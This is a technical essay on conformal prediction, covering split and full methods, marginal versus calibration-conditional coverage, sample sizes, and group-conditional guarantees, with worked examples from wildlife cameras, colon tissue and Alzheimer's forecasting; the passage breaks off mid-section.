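# Conformal prediction as a tool for reliable AI: what it can and cannot certify about deployed learning systems

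## What is conformal prediction, and why does its guarantee hold?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error on a machine-learning model's output. The model alone returns one answer, such as a diagnosis, a house price, or the name of the animal in a photograph. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, called the prediction set, and the user decides in advance how often that set may miss the true answer, for example one time in ten. The set is a list when the answers are labels and usually an interval when they are numbers. The method works with any model and needs no retraining, but it does require labelled examples that were not used in training and one assumption about how those examples relate to later cases.

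Most models already supply some kind of confidence figure. An image classifier outputs a probability for every label, and a language model will give a percentage when prompted. But nothing guarantees that these figures match how often the model is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their favoured answers averaged 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right. The gap varied with difficulty, so a user could not correct for it by subtracting nine points. On easy science and reading questions, most of the models were underconfident. On the hardest version of a task about guessing how long a person will live, their stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

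Stated confidence remains unreliable even in better models. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and were scored on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Five did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would have done. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best, erred towards too little confidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap, in a harder setting. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then tried to settle them. Over the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

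The figures were badly wrong, but their order carried information. About 71% of the time, a conjecture that the model settled had received a higher figure than one it failed on, though this estimate is rough because there were only nine successes. Conformal prediction takes from the model only an ordering of answers from more to less plausible, and uses labelled examples to set the cutoff.

### From scores to a prediction set

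The ordering comes from a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the model's output for an input. For classifiers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with the simplest score, one minus the probability the model gives the label. A label with probability 0.8 scores 0.2, and a label with probability 0.05 scores 0.95.

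The form of the method in general use is split conformal prediction, and it runs as follows.

1. Train a model on one part of the data, or take a model that somebody else has trained.
2. Take n labelled examples that the training never touched. These are the calibration set. Compute the score of the true answer for each one.
3. Choose an error level α, the share of prediction sets that may miss the truth. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the half-brackets mean rounding up.
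4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and keep each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

A small invented example shows all of it. A camera in a nature reserve photographs passing animals, and a classifier sorts the pictures into fox, coyote, dog and wolf. A ranger labels 19 fresh pictures by hand and accepts an error level of 0.1. The scores of the 19 true labels, sorted, are:

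0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.91

Here (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. For every later picture, the ranger keeps each label to which the model gives a probability of at least 28%, because those labels have scores of 0.72 or less.

| New picture | fox | coyote | dog | wolf | Prediction set |
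|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | fox |
| At dusk | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.04 | fox, coyote |
| Badly blurred | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | none |

The dusk picture gets two labels because it gives the model less information, which is how the method is meant to work. The blurred picture gets an empty set because the model is so unsure what the animal is that no label reaches 28%. This is an oddity of this particular score. An empty set always misses the true label, so it counts toward the permitted 10% of misses. The ranger can always put the top label back in, since adding labels to a set never lowers its chance of containing the true one.

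The "+ 1" in the formula matters a good deal when there are few examples. With ten calibration examples and the same error level, leaving it out would set the threshold at the ninth smallest score. Nine of the ten examples lie at or below that score, but a new case would do so only 9 times in 11, or about 82% of the time. With the "+ 1", k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest score and the rate is 10 in 11, or about 91%.

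With eight examples, the formula gives k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The largest of them is too low to be the threshold, because a new score exceeds it one time in nine, about 11%, which is more than the error level allows. The threshold therefore has to be infinite, and every possible answer stays in the set. The ranger gets back "fox, coyote, dog or wolf" for each picture, which includes the right answer but doesn't help identify the animal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes this case in its definition of the threshold. A finite threshold exists only if n + 1 is at least 1/α, which requires at least nine examples for an error level of 10% and at least 99 for an error level of 1%.

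### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires one assumption, that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack also satisfy it, even though they aren't independent, since each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability is therefore a little weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws. In the ranger's case, it means that each of the twenty pictures was equally likely to be the new, unlabelled one.

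The model was finished before calibration began, so the score is a fixed formula, and applying a fixed formula to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores. Consider the 19 calibration scores together with the score of the new picture's true label, which exists even though nobody can compute it yet. Suppose for now that no two of these twenty scores are equal. If we sort them by size, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the twenty positions.

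The prediction set contains the true label when that label's score does not exceed the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 17 calibration scores lie below the true label's score, which puts it among the 18 lowest of the twenty scores. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. The ranger does not need to know which label is true, because the procedure tests all four, including the true one.

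With n examples in place of 19 the same argument gives a chance of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one, the result lies between two bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound is the guarantee, and the upper bound limits how far coverage (the probability that the set contains the true answer) can exceed it. With 500 calibration examples and an error level of 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. The sets can still be large, but no larger than the model's errors, as measured by the chosen score, require.

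When scores tie, the upper bound on coverage can fail, but the lower bound still holds. The prediction set includes any value whose score equals the threshold, so ties can only raise coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie to the upper bound. This correction is negligible for finely graded scores, but it could be large for scores based on the percentages that language models state, which tend to be round. On the lifespan task, Michael and colleagues counted 91% of the chat models' figures as rounded. Adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties.

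The proof requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It does not require a normal distribution, a large sample or a good model, although a poor model will need large sets to reach the same coverage. Reusing pictures from the training data for calibration would break exchangeability. The ranger's model would have fitted those pictures too closely, so their scores would be too low and a new picture would tend to score higher than most of them. The threshold would then be too strict, and the sets would leave out the correct label too often.

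The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both the draw of the calibration set and the new case, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If a thousand rangers each drew their own 19 calibration pictures and then one new picture, about 900 of them would find the true animal in their prediction set. One ranger's 19 pictures may happen to give a laxer or stricter threshold than another's, so the figure for a single system can differ from 90%. The average also includes all the animals that pass the camera, easy and hard alike, so 90% is not the probability that the set for a particular photograph contains the true animal.

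The queue argument also gives each candidate label a p-value in the ordinary statistical sense. It is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, all divided by n + 1. For the dusk picture, "fox" scores 0.45, and five of the 19 calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 6/20 = 0.30. The p-values for "coyote", "dog" and "wolf" are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The smaller the p-value, the more surprising the picture would be, compared with the calibration pictures, if that label were the true one. Keeping every label whose p-value exceeds α gives the same prediction set as before, fox and coyote. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this to show that conformal prediction is a permutation test, a much older tool, run once for every possible label.

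### The choice of score

The guarantee holds for any score, so the choice of score affects only how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and colleagues still call it the single most important decision in applying the method. When a model predicts a number, the simplest score is the distance between the true value and the predicted one. If the threshold comes out at £20,000 for a model of house prices, every home gets an interval of £20,000 either side of the prediction, even though a converted lighthouse is harder to price than a standard flat. Dividing that distance by an estimate of how noisy prices are for that kind of home gives narrow intervals where the model does well and wide ones where it does not.

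Another approach, conformalized quantile regression, trains the model to predict a low and a high price instead of a single one, for instance the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is the distance from the true price to the nearer end of that range, counted as positive if the price falls outside the range and negative if it falls inside. Calibration then widens the range if it was too narrow and shrinks it if it was too wide. The intervals need not be symmetric, which suits prices.

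Classifiers can also use a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question. With this score, a picture with four nearly equal probabilities typically gets a long list, whereas the ranger got an empty one with the simpler score. The simpler score yields the shortest lists on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that it does so by covering hard groups of cases too seldom and easy ones too often.

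### The full version, and how the split version replaced it

Split conformal prediction cannot use the examples in the calibration set to train the model. The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, uses every example for both training and calibration. For each possible answer to the new case, it adds the case to the training data with that answer attached, retrains the model from scratch, and scores all the examples with the retrained model. If the new case looks no stranger than the rest, the answer stays in the prediction set. When the procedure tries the true answer, it treats the new case exactly like every other example, so the queue argument applies again. This symmetry holds only if the training procedure ignores the order of the examples.

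Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) worked this out for the support vector machine in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2013. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small share of the training examples, called support vectors. They used it to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, fitting the machine twice for each new digit, once with the label 2 and once with the label 7. Suppose that labelling the digit 7 makes it a support vector, and that only 5% of all examples are support vectors. If 7 is the correct label, exchangeability implies that the new digit had about a 5% chance of being one. So either the label 7 is wrong or a one-in-twenty event has occurred, and they assign 95% confidence to the answer "2".

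In their experiment, which used 800 training digits and 100 test digits, the algorithm made five mistakes and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one mistake. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and attached their own confidence figures to them, which is close to how people use conformal prediction today.

Fitting two models per digit was practical, but a modern image classifier may have a thousand labels, and full conformal prediction would then train a thousand networks for each photograph. For numerical answers there are infinitely many candidates, although shortcuts exist for some simple models. Split conformal prediction trains only one model, and it also works with a model that the user bought and cannot retrain. Intermediate methods such as cross-conformal prediction and CV+, a relative of cross-validation, train a handful of models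 and make fuller use of the data. But few methods improve on the split version when data are plentiful and training takes a lot of computation, and most people now mean the split version when they say conformal prediction.

Vovk had studied under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, and the nonconformity score derives from Kolmogorov's work on what makes one item in a sequence atypical. After the 1998 paper, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, added a second figure to each prediction to indicate how reliable the data behind it were. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book came out in 2005 and became the standard reference. For some years only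 a fairly small group worked on the subject. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with bringing it to statisticians in the United States during the 2010s. Machine-learning researchers followed once they had large neural networks that they could not analyse directly and whose probabilities they did not quite trust. By 2020 the *Washington Post* was using the method to estimate the votes still uncounted on the night of the presidential election.

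### What its advocates claim for AI risk

As conformal prediction became more widely used, the claims made for it grew broader. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) sort the risks of AI into seven categories and discuss what the method could do about each. They subdivide two of the categories, giving ten entries in total.

| Risk | What Bellotti and Zhao offer against it |
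|---|---|
| Poor performance: unreliable confidence figures | The coverage guarantee |
| Poor performance: a changed population | A running test that raises an alarm when new data stop being exchangeable with the old |
| Poor performance: unusual inputs | Nonconformity scores as a detector of anomalies |
| Bias: predictions skewed against a group | Nothing |
| Bias: worse performance for a group | Separate calibration for each group, or adjustment of the scores |
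| Human–AI interaction | Prediction sets that users can rely on |
| Objective misalignment | Nothing |
| Security and privacy | Nothing |
| Ethics, law and accountability | Uncertainty figures to show to regulators |
| Broad social consequences | Not in their table of remedies |

Only the first row applies the theorem directly. Even there, Bellotti and Zhao advise checking coverage on real data, because the data may not be exchangeable and the software may have errors. The remedy for a changed population is to monitor coverage, since a drift away from the chosen level probably means the exchangeability assumption has failed. This is a sensible way to detect a problem, but it doesn't provide a guarantee about the new population. The entries on human users and regulators are supported by argument, without experiments.

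Their weakest claim seems to be that an unusual input will produce a large prediction set, which would warn the user. Whether it does depends on the score. With the plain error score, every interval has the same width, whether the property is a lighthouse or a flat. In the ranger's example, the picture the model could not identify produced an empty set. A classifier that assigns high confidence to a wrong label for an unfamiliar kind of input will return a single label. They point out that a score can be designed to pick out unusual inputs, but the detection then comes from the design of the score. They cite a study of ships' tracks in which such a score found anomalous routes with few false alarms.

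The rows marked "nothing" cover problems that need other remedies. Security and privacy are left to computer security, and objective misalignment, where a system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, is left to more careful specification and validation. For skewed predictions, the proposed remedy is better data or a corrected model. Conformal prediction has little to offer here because "the truth" in its guarantee is whatever label the calibration examples carry. One case in the paper is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down applications from women. If the labels in such a system record past hiring decisions, and those decisions were unfair, then a prediction set with 90% coverage contains the unfair decision nine times out of ten.

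## What does the guarantee say about the one system that goes into use?

Marginal coverage averages over every calibration set a user might have drawn, but a hospital that calibrates a diagnostic model on 200 labelled cases has drawn only one. That set fixes the threshold for every later patient. People normally use split conformal prediction this way, as Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. The hospital therefore needs to know its calibration-conditional coverage, which is how often prediction sets built with its own threshold will contain the true diagnosis.

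The marginal guarantee alone would allow the deployed system's coverage to be far below 90%. In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) describe the worst case, in which nine in ten draws of the data produce a system whose sets always contain the truth, and the other one produces a system whose sets never do. Average coverage is still 90%. Split conformal prediction rules this out when the data are independent, because its coverage then follows a known distribution that narrows as the calibration set grows.

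### How widely coverage varies

The threshold is 0.72, the 18th smallest of the scores from the ranger's 19 labelled pictures. The coverage of the ranger's system is the share of all the camera's future pictures whose true labels score 0.72 or less.

Now replace each calibration score with its percentile in that long list of future scores. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The ranger's coverage is the percentile of the threshold, so it behaves like the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In general it behaves like the k-th smallest of n such numbers, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. That quantity has a standard distribution:

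calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Across possible calibration sets, the deployed system's coverage has mean k/(n + 1), which is the marginal coverage. Its variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so quadrupling the calibration set roughly halves the standard deviation.

The chance of a bad draw also follows from the picture of random numbers. The k-th smallest number lies below some level t exactly when at least k of the n numbers do. With ten calibration examples and an error level of 0.1, k is 10, so coverage falls below 85% only if all ten numbers do. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

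| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | about 1 in a million |

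Nineteen examples do no better than ten in the last column because, with ten, rounding up sets the threshold at the largest score, which raises mean coverage. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate that with 30 examples, coverage has about a 15% chance of falling below 85% and about a 4% chance of falling below 80%.

If a thousand rangers each calibrated a system with 19 pictures, about 420 of the systems would have coverage below 90%, and about 80 of those would have coverage below 80%. The rangers could not tell from their calibration pictures which systems these were.

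Ties between scores don't weaken this guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that even without the assumption of continuous scores, coverage is at least as likely to clear any given level as the Beta distribution implies. The guarantee does depend on independence, though. Exchangeability was enough for the marginal guarantee, but a shuffled pack of twenty numbered cards shows why it isn't enough here. Once nineteen cards are on the table, the twentieth is no longer random, and the threshold either covers it or doesn't. Coverage given the first nineteen is therefore 100% or 0%, which is the worst case again.

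Real data can also fail to be independent. If the camera takes bursts, the ranger's 19 pictures might show only four animals and would carry much less information than pictures from 19 separate visits. Ramos and colleagues study clustered data of this kind and show that dependence among the calibration scores changes the distribution of coverage. Entering n = 19 in the formula would therefore give the wrong distribution.

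### A test on images of colon tissue

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues measured this spread on a medical task in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They trained a model on 10,000 small patches of stained colon tissue to sort them into nine types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. They split the remaining data into two parts and drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 patches from one part. They calibrated the model on each set, with a target coverage of 90%, and measured the resulting coverage on the other part.

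Average coverage across calibration sets exceeded 90% at every size, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the sets of ten patches produced a system with coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. Coverage below 85% disappeared only with sets of 200 patches.

The experiment therefore confirms the theory, and Kladny and colleagues instead criticize how people use it. They argue that the marginal guarantee describes a clinic that collects a fresh calibration set before every round of use. Real clinics calibrate once or at long intervals, because expert labels are scarce. Advocates of the method often point out that its guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. A clinician who hears this may conclude that ten labelled images are enough, and could end up with a system that misses the right tissue type far more often than one time in ten. Kladny and colleagues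 warn that, at worst, this contributes to misdiagnosis.

This argument seems right as a warning about small samples. It is weaker as an objection to conformal prediction in general, because there are two remedies, both of which Kladny and colleagues acknowledge. One is a larger calibration set, and the other is a guarantee about the single system, which they consider informative only when the calibration set is very large. They also say that their argument does not generally apply to several related methods, such as "PAC confidence sets" ("probably approximately correct"), where the user states both a coverage level and a degree of confidence in reaching it.

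### How many examples are enough?

A guarantee of that second kind has been available for split conformal prediction since Vovk (2012) published *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* ("inductive" is the older name for the split version). It needs one more number from the user: δ, the acceptable chance of drawing a bad calibration set. For independent data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

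share of future prediction sets that miss the truth ≤ α + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With an error level of 0.1, a thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so the user can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 86.1%. By the same formula, a margin of γ requires at least ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) examples. For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 3,745 examples.

That figure is higher than necessary because the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that does not use the fact that misses are rare. Vovk also gives an exact condition, which is equivalent to inverting the Beta distribution. Let E be the highest miss rate the user will tolerate. The guarantee holds if the probability of at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ − 1 successes in n independent trials, each with success probability E, is no more than δ (the half-brackets mean rounding down). Under this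 condition, about 650 examples are enough for the two-point margin.

The user can also remove the margin by running the method at a stricter error level than the one they want, which means picking a higher calibration score as the threshold. The next table applies the exact condition to a user who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%.

| Calibration examples | Usual threshold | Threshold for 95% confidence | Mean coverage with that threshold |
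|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | no finite threshold | not applicable |
| 50 | 46th | 49th | 96.1% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% |

Ten examples are too few for this guarantee, since even setting the threshold at the largest of ten scores gives coverage below 90% about a third of the time. The guarantee requires at least 29 examples. With 200, the number at which the shortfall vanished in the tissue experiment, meeting the guarantee makes prediction sets somewhat larger than necessary, with coverage of 93.5% on average instead of 90%. So "very large" looks like an overstatement for a target of 90%, although the number of examples needed rises steeply when the permitted miss rate is very small.

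The 95% still describes the procedure, not the individual system. Among a hundred hospitals that follow the procedure, about five may end up with coverage below 90% without knowing it. But the guarantee is now about coverage across all of one hospital's patients, which the marginal guarantee does not address.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short new proof of Vovk's formula and a sharper version whose margin shrinks with the error level α, roughly in proportion to √(α(1 − α)/n). With a thousand examples and 95% confidence, the improvement at an error level of 0.1 is modest, from 3.9 percentage points to 2.8. At an error level of 0.01, the margin falls from 3.9 points to 1.3, which matters more because Vovk's margin would allow a miss rate almost five times the one requested.

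He also bounds coverage from above if the scores have no ties, so a user can check that the sets are not needlessly large. No analysis could improve much on this rate because, as Duchi points out, it matches the accuracy with which anyone could estimate a system's coverage from n examples.

This is close to ordinary testing, as Vovk notes. If someone guesses a threshold, then runs the system on n fresh labelled cases and counts the misses, an almost identical binomial formula bounds the true miss rate. With conformal prediction, the user chooses the miss rate first and obtains the threshold from the data. That is convenient, but for a single system it provides about as much assurance as a test set of the same size as the calibration set.

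A user with enough labels can do both. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes a "Small-Sample Beta Correction", which takes the target coverage and the confidence and returns the least strict threshold that meets them, much as in the table above. The user then freezes the threshold and checks the system on a separate audit set, using binomial confidence intervals. The audit also measures what coverage does not, such as how often the system returns a single, wrong label. Zwart warns against reusing the calibration examples for the audit, because the threshold was fitted to them and the counts would no longer come from independent trials.

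Some users cannot get a few hundred calibration examples for each threshold. For instance, an aircraft designer who replaces slow engineering simulations with a fast learned model may want a separate margin of error for each region of the airframe, but have only a few data points for some regions. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, by Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), offers a guarantee for the single calibrated system that remains informative when the calibration set is small and converges to the standard guarantee as the set grows. Free software is available to apply it. The intervals for regions with few points still have to be wide, because no correction can add information that the data lack.

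### Methods that train and calibrate on the same data

Full conformal prediction and its variants that need less computation set no examples aside for calibration. For these methods, the corresponding quantity is training-conditional coverage, the coverage of one system given the data used to build it.

Bian and Barber studied whether four methods can guarantee coverage for the single system that goes into use. They compared split and full conformal prediction with CV+, which divides the data into folds and trains one model without each fold, and jackknife+, which trains one model without each single example. They found that split conformal prediction and CV+ have such guarantees for any model. They also proved that no such guarantee is possible for full conformal prediction or jackknife+ without further assumptions. Whenever the inputs vary continuously, some training algorithm produces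 the worst case with either method, in which coverage is close to zero for roughly a share α of all training sets.

The difference comes from whether the scores are independent. In split conformal prediction, the calibration scores are independent once the model is fixed, and with enough of them the threshold gets close to its ideal value. The same holds within each fold of CV+. In jackknife+, each example helps to train the models that score all the others, so the scores can all be wrong at the same time.

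The guarantee for CV+ is much looser than the one for split conformal prediction. It allows a miss rate of 2α plus a margin that depends on the size of a single fold. With 500 examples in 20 folds, an error level α of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guaranteed coverage is only about 11%. Even with 1,000 examples in every fold, it is 69%. CV+ performs far better than this in practice, but the split guarantee is more useful for certifying one system.

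The algorithm in the impossibility proof assigns each training example a number, adds the numbers so that the total wraps around like the hours on a clock, and uses the total to choose between two very different predictions. Adding one example can flip every prediction. Bian and Barber call such algorithms "extremely unrealistic". They also tested whether ordinary algorithms could fail in the same way.

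One simulation tested linear regression with 500 training examples, a target miss rate of 10% and between 125 and 1,000 input variables, with 200 trials per setting. Full conformal prediction and jackknife+ mostly stayed near the target, but with 500 variables a large fraction of the trials had substantially higher miss rates. This kind of regression is unstable when there are about as many variables as examples, so a small change in the data can greatly change the fitted model. Split conformal prediction trained its model on only 250 examples, so its regression was unstable at 250 variables, but its miss rate stayed close to 10% even there.

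Both methods regain a guarantee for the single system if the model is stable, meaning that adding or removing a few examples barely changes its predictions. Liang and Barber (2023) proved this in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, though the guarantee requires slightly wider intervals. Gibbs and Candès (2025) showed in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* that the widening is unnecessary for linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, where the number of variables grows in step with the number of examples. In that setting, the coverage of ordinary full conformal prediction converges to the target. In their simulations, the theory was already accurate with 200 examples and 20 variables.

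This result is consistent with the failures at 500 variables, because Bian and Barber set their penalty almost to zero, and the penalty stabilizes the fit. But the result covers only linear models, under fairly strong assumptions about the data. Anyone who wants to use full conformal prediction with a large neural network would have to show that its training is stable, which is hard. Setting aside a few hundred labelled examples and using split conformal prediction is usually the easier way to get a guarantee for the system in use.

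## Can the average hide failures on particular people or cases?

A system with 95% coverage could fail for every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the population, as long as it succeeded for everyone else. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25, provided they were right often enough for older patients. More calibration data would not fix this, because it only brings the average closer to its target.

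A group's size limits its miss rate. If every miss falls on one group, its miss rate is the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of the population. At 90% coverage, the miss rate can therefore be at most 20% for a group that makes up half the population, but up to 100% for a group that makes up a tenth.

Real gaps are smaller than that, but they can fall on the patients who most need a good forecast. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers, which are measurements that track the disease before and after symptoms appear. In one cohort of 400 people, with a single threshold and a target of 90%, the prediction intervals contained the true value for 90.6% of men's visits but only 82.5% of visits by the most severely impaired patients. The second figure is rough because it comes from just 40 visits. Large forecasting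 errors were more common among the severely impaired, so a threshold that suited the whole cohort made their intervals too narrow.

What each patient would like is input-conditional coverage, which means 90% coverage among people with exactly her age, symptoms and history.

### Why no method can promise this for every input

Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that a method that guarantees input-conditional coverage for every possible population must return useless answers. Their proof concerns numerical answers, for which the intervals become infinitely long. Vovk gave a version in the same year that also covers labels.

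To see why, suppose the ranger wants 90% coverage for every kind of picture her camera takes, however finely she describes it, without assuming anything about the animals. Some kind of picture will be so rare that her labelled examples almost certainly include none of it. A second reserve could be identical to hers except that every animal in those rare pictures is a wolf. Her data would look the same in either reserve, so the method must treat the rare pictures the same way in both. In the second reserve it must include "wolf" in 90% of its sets for these pictures, so it must do the same in hers. The same argument applies to fox, coyote and dog, so the sets for these pictures contain 3.6 of the four labels on average. With a thousand possible labels, they would contain 900.

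The argument fails for inputs that recur. If the only inputs were sex and blood group, a hospital could collect enough patients with each combination to calibrate separately for each. But nearly every photograph or detailed medical record is unique, so the argument still holds for those inputs.

### Protecting every group above a certain size

A more modest aim is to protect every group that makes up at least some share δ of the population. An easy way to do this is to run the ordinary method at the stricter error level α × δ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, marginal coverage is 99.5%, so only one case in 200 is a miss. Even if all the misses fall on a group that makes up one case in 20, that group's miss rate is one in ten.

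This requires wider intervals and more calibration examples. The table shows both for an error level of 0.1 and normally distributed errors of equal spread.

| Smallest group protected | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest calibration examples | Width compared with a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 90% | 9 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 98% | 49 | 1.41 |
| 5% | 99.5% | 199 | 1.71 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 2.00 |

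If errors are normally distributed, a margin of £20,000 on a house price would have to grow to about £34,000 to protect every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The increase is greater if large errors are more common. With double-exponential errors, for instance, the margin would be about £46,000.

Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better when the inputs vary continuously. However much data a method has, its intervals must be about as long on average as the shortest ones that would achieve the stricter marginal coverage. Their exact bound allows a slightly shorter average, because a method can occasionally return an empty set at random. In the table's 5% case this doesn't help, and the bound equals the full width of the 99.5% interval.

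The proof turns an apparently irrelevant group into one that the guarantee covers. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, and consider the 5% of patients whose outcomes it is least likely to cover. These patients share an unusual outcome, but the guarantee applies only to groups defined by their inputs. The proof replaces the population with a very long list of patients drawn from it. No two patients on the list have identical inputs, so the inputs alone can pick out the patients with unusual outcomes, and the guarantee applies to them as a group. A sample of a few hundred patients from the list looks just like a sample from the population, so the method must do equally well on the real population. It must therefore cover 90% of the outcomes it was least likely to cover, which requires very wide intervals.

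### Groups named in advance

Guarantees for groups are much easier to obtain if the user lists the groups beforehand. In Mondrian conformal prediction, each group gets its own threshold from its own calibration examples. New members of a group are exchangeable with that group's calibration examples, so the original proof applies within each group.

The minimum of nine examples at an error level of 0.1 then applies to each group separately. If a hospital has 200 calibration patients and a group makes up 4% of them, the group has only eight, and its members get prediction sets that contain every possible answer. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples, and the hospital would need 2,500 calibration patients to reach 100 in this group. Even then, the group's coverage would vary from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of three percentage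 points. A hospital with 40 groups of 100 calibration patients each should expect about two of them to have coverage below 85%.

Separate thresholds can lower coverage when groups are too small. Zhong and colleagues considered infinitely wide intervals useless to a clinician, so when a group had too few examples for a finite threshold, they used its largest score instead. A group with three calibration patients then has coverage of only 3/4. For people with two copies of the gene variant APOE4, a strong risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, separate calibration lowered coverage from 95.6% to 57.8%, against a target of 95%. Zhong and colleagues raised it to 93.3% by pooling scores from several rounds of training and never letting a group's threshold fall below the common one. The resulting intervals were about a third wider than those from the common threshold.

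The groups can also be the true answers. If one animal in 20 is a wolf, the ranger's sets could have 90% coverage and still leave out "wolf" every time a wolf appears. To prevent this, she can compare the score for "wolf" only with the scores from calibration pictures of wolves, the score for "fox" only with those from pictures of foxes, and so on. This gives class-conditional coverage. She needs at least nine pictures of wolves, or about 180 pictures in all, because with fewer wolves "wolf" appears in every set.

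Vovk tested this on 4,601 emails with an error level of 5%. With a single threshold, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate email and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. Using a separate threshold for each class brought both figures to about 5.1%. In medicine, the same technique can set separate limits on how often a test misses a disease and how often it raises a false alarm.

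### Groups that overlap

Most people belong to several groups at once, and calibrating every combination separately soon leaves too little data for each. Five age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead build each threshold by adding a contribution for each group a person belongs to. The threshold for a woman over 60 includes one contribution for women and another for people over 60.

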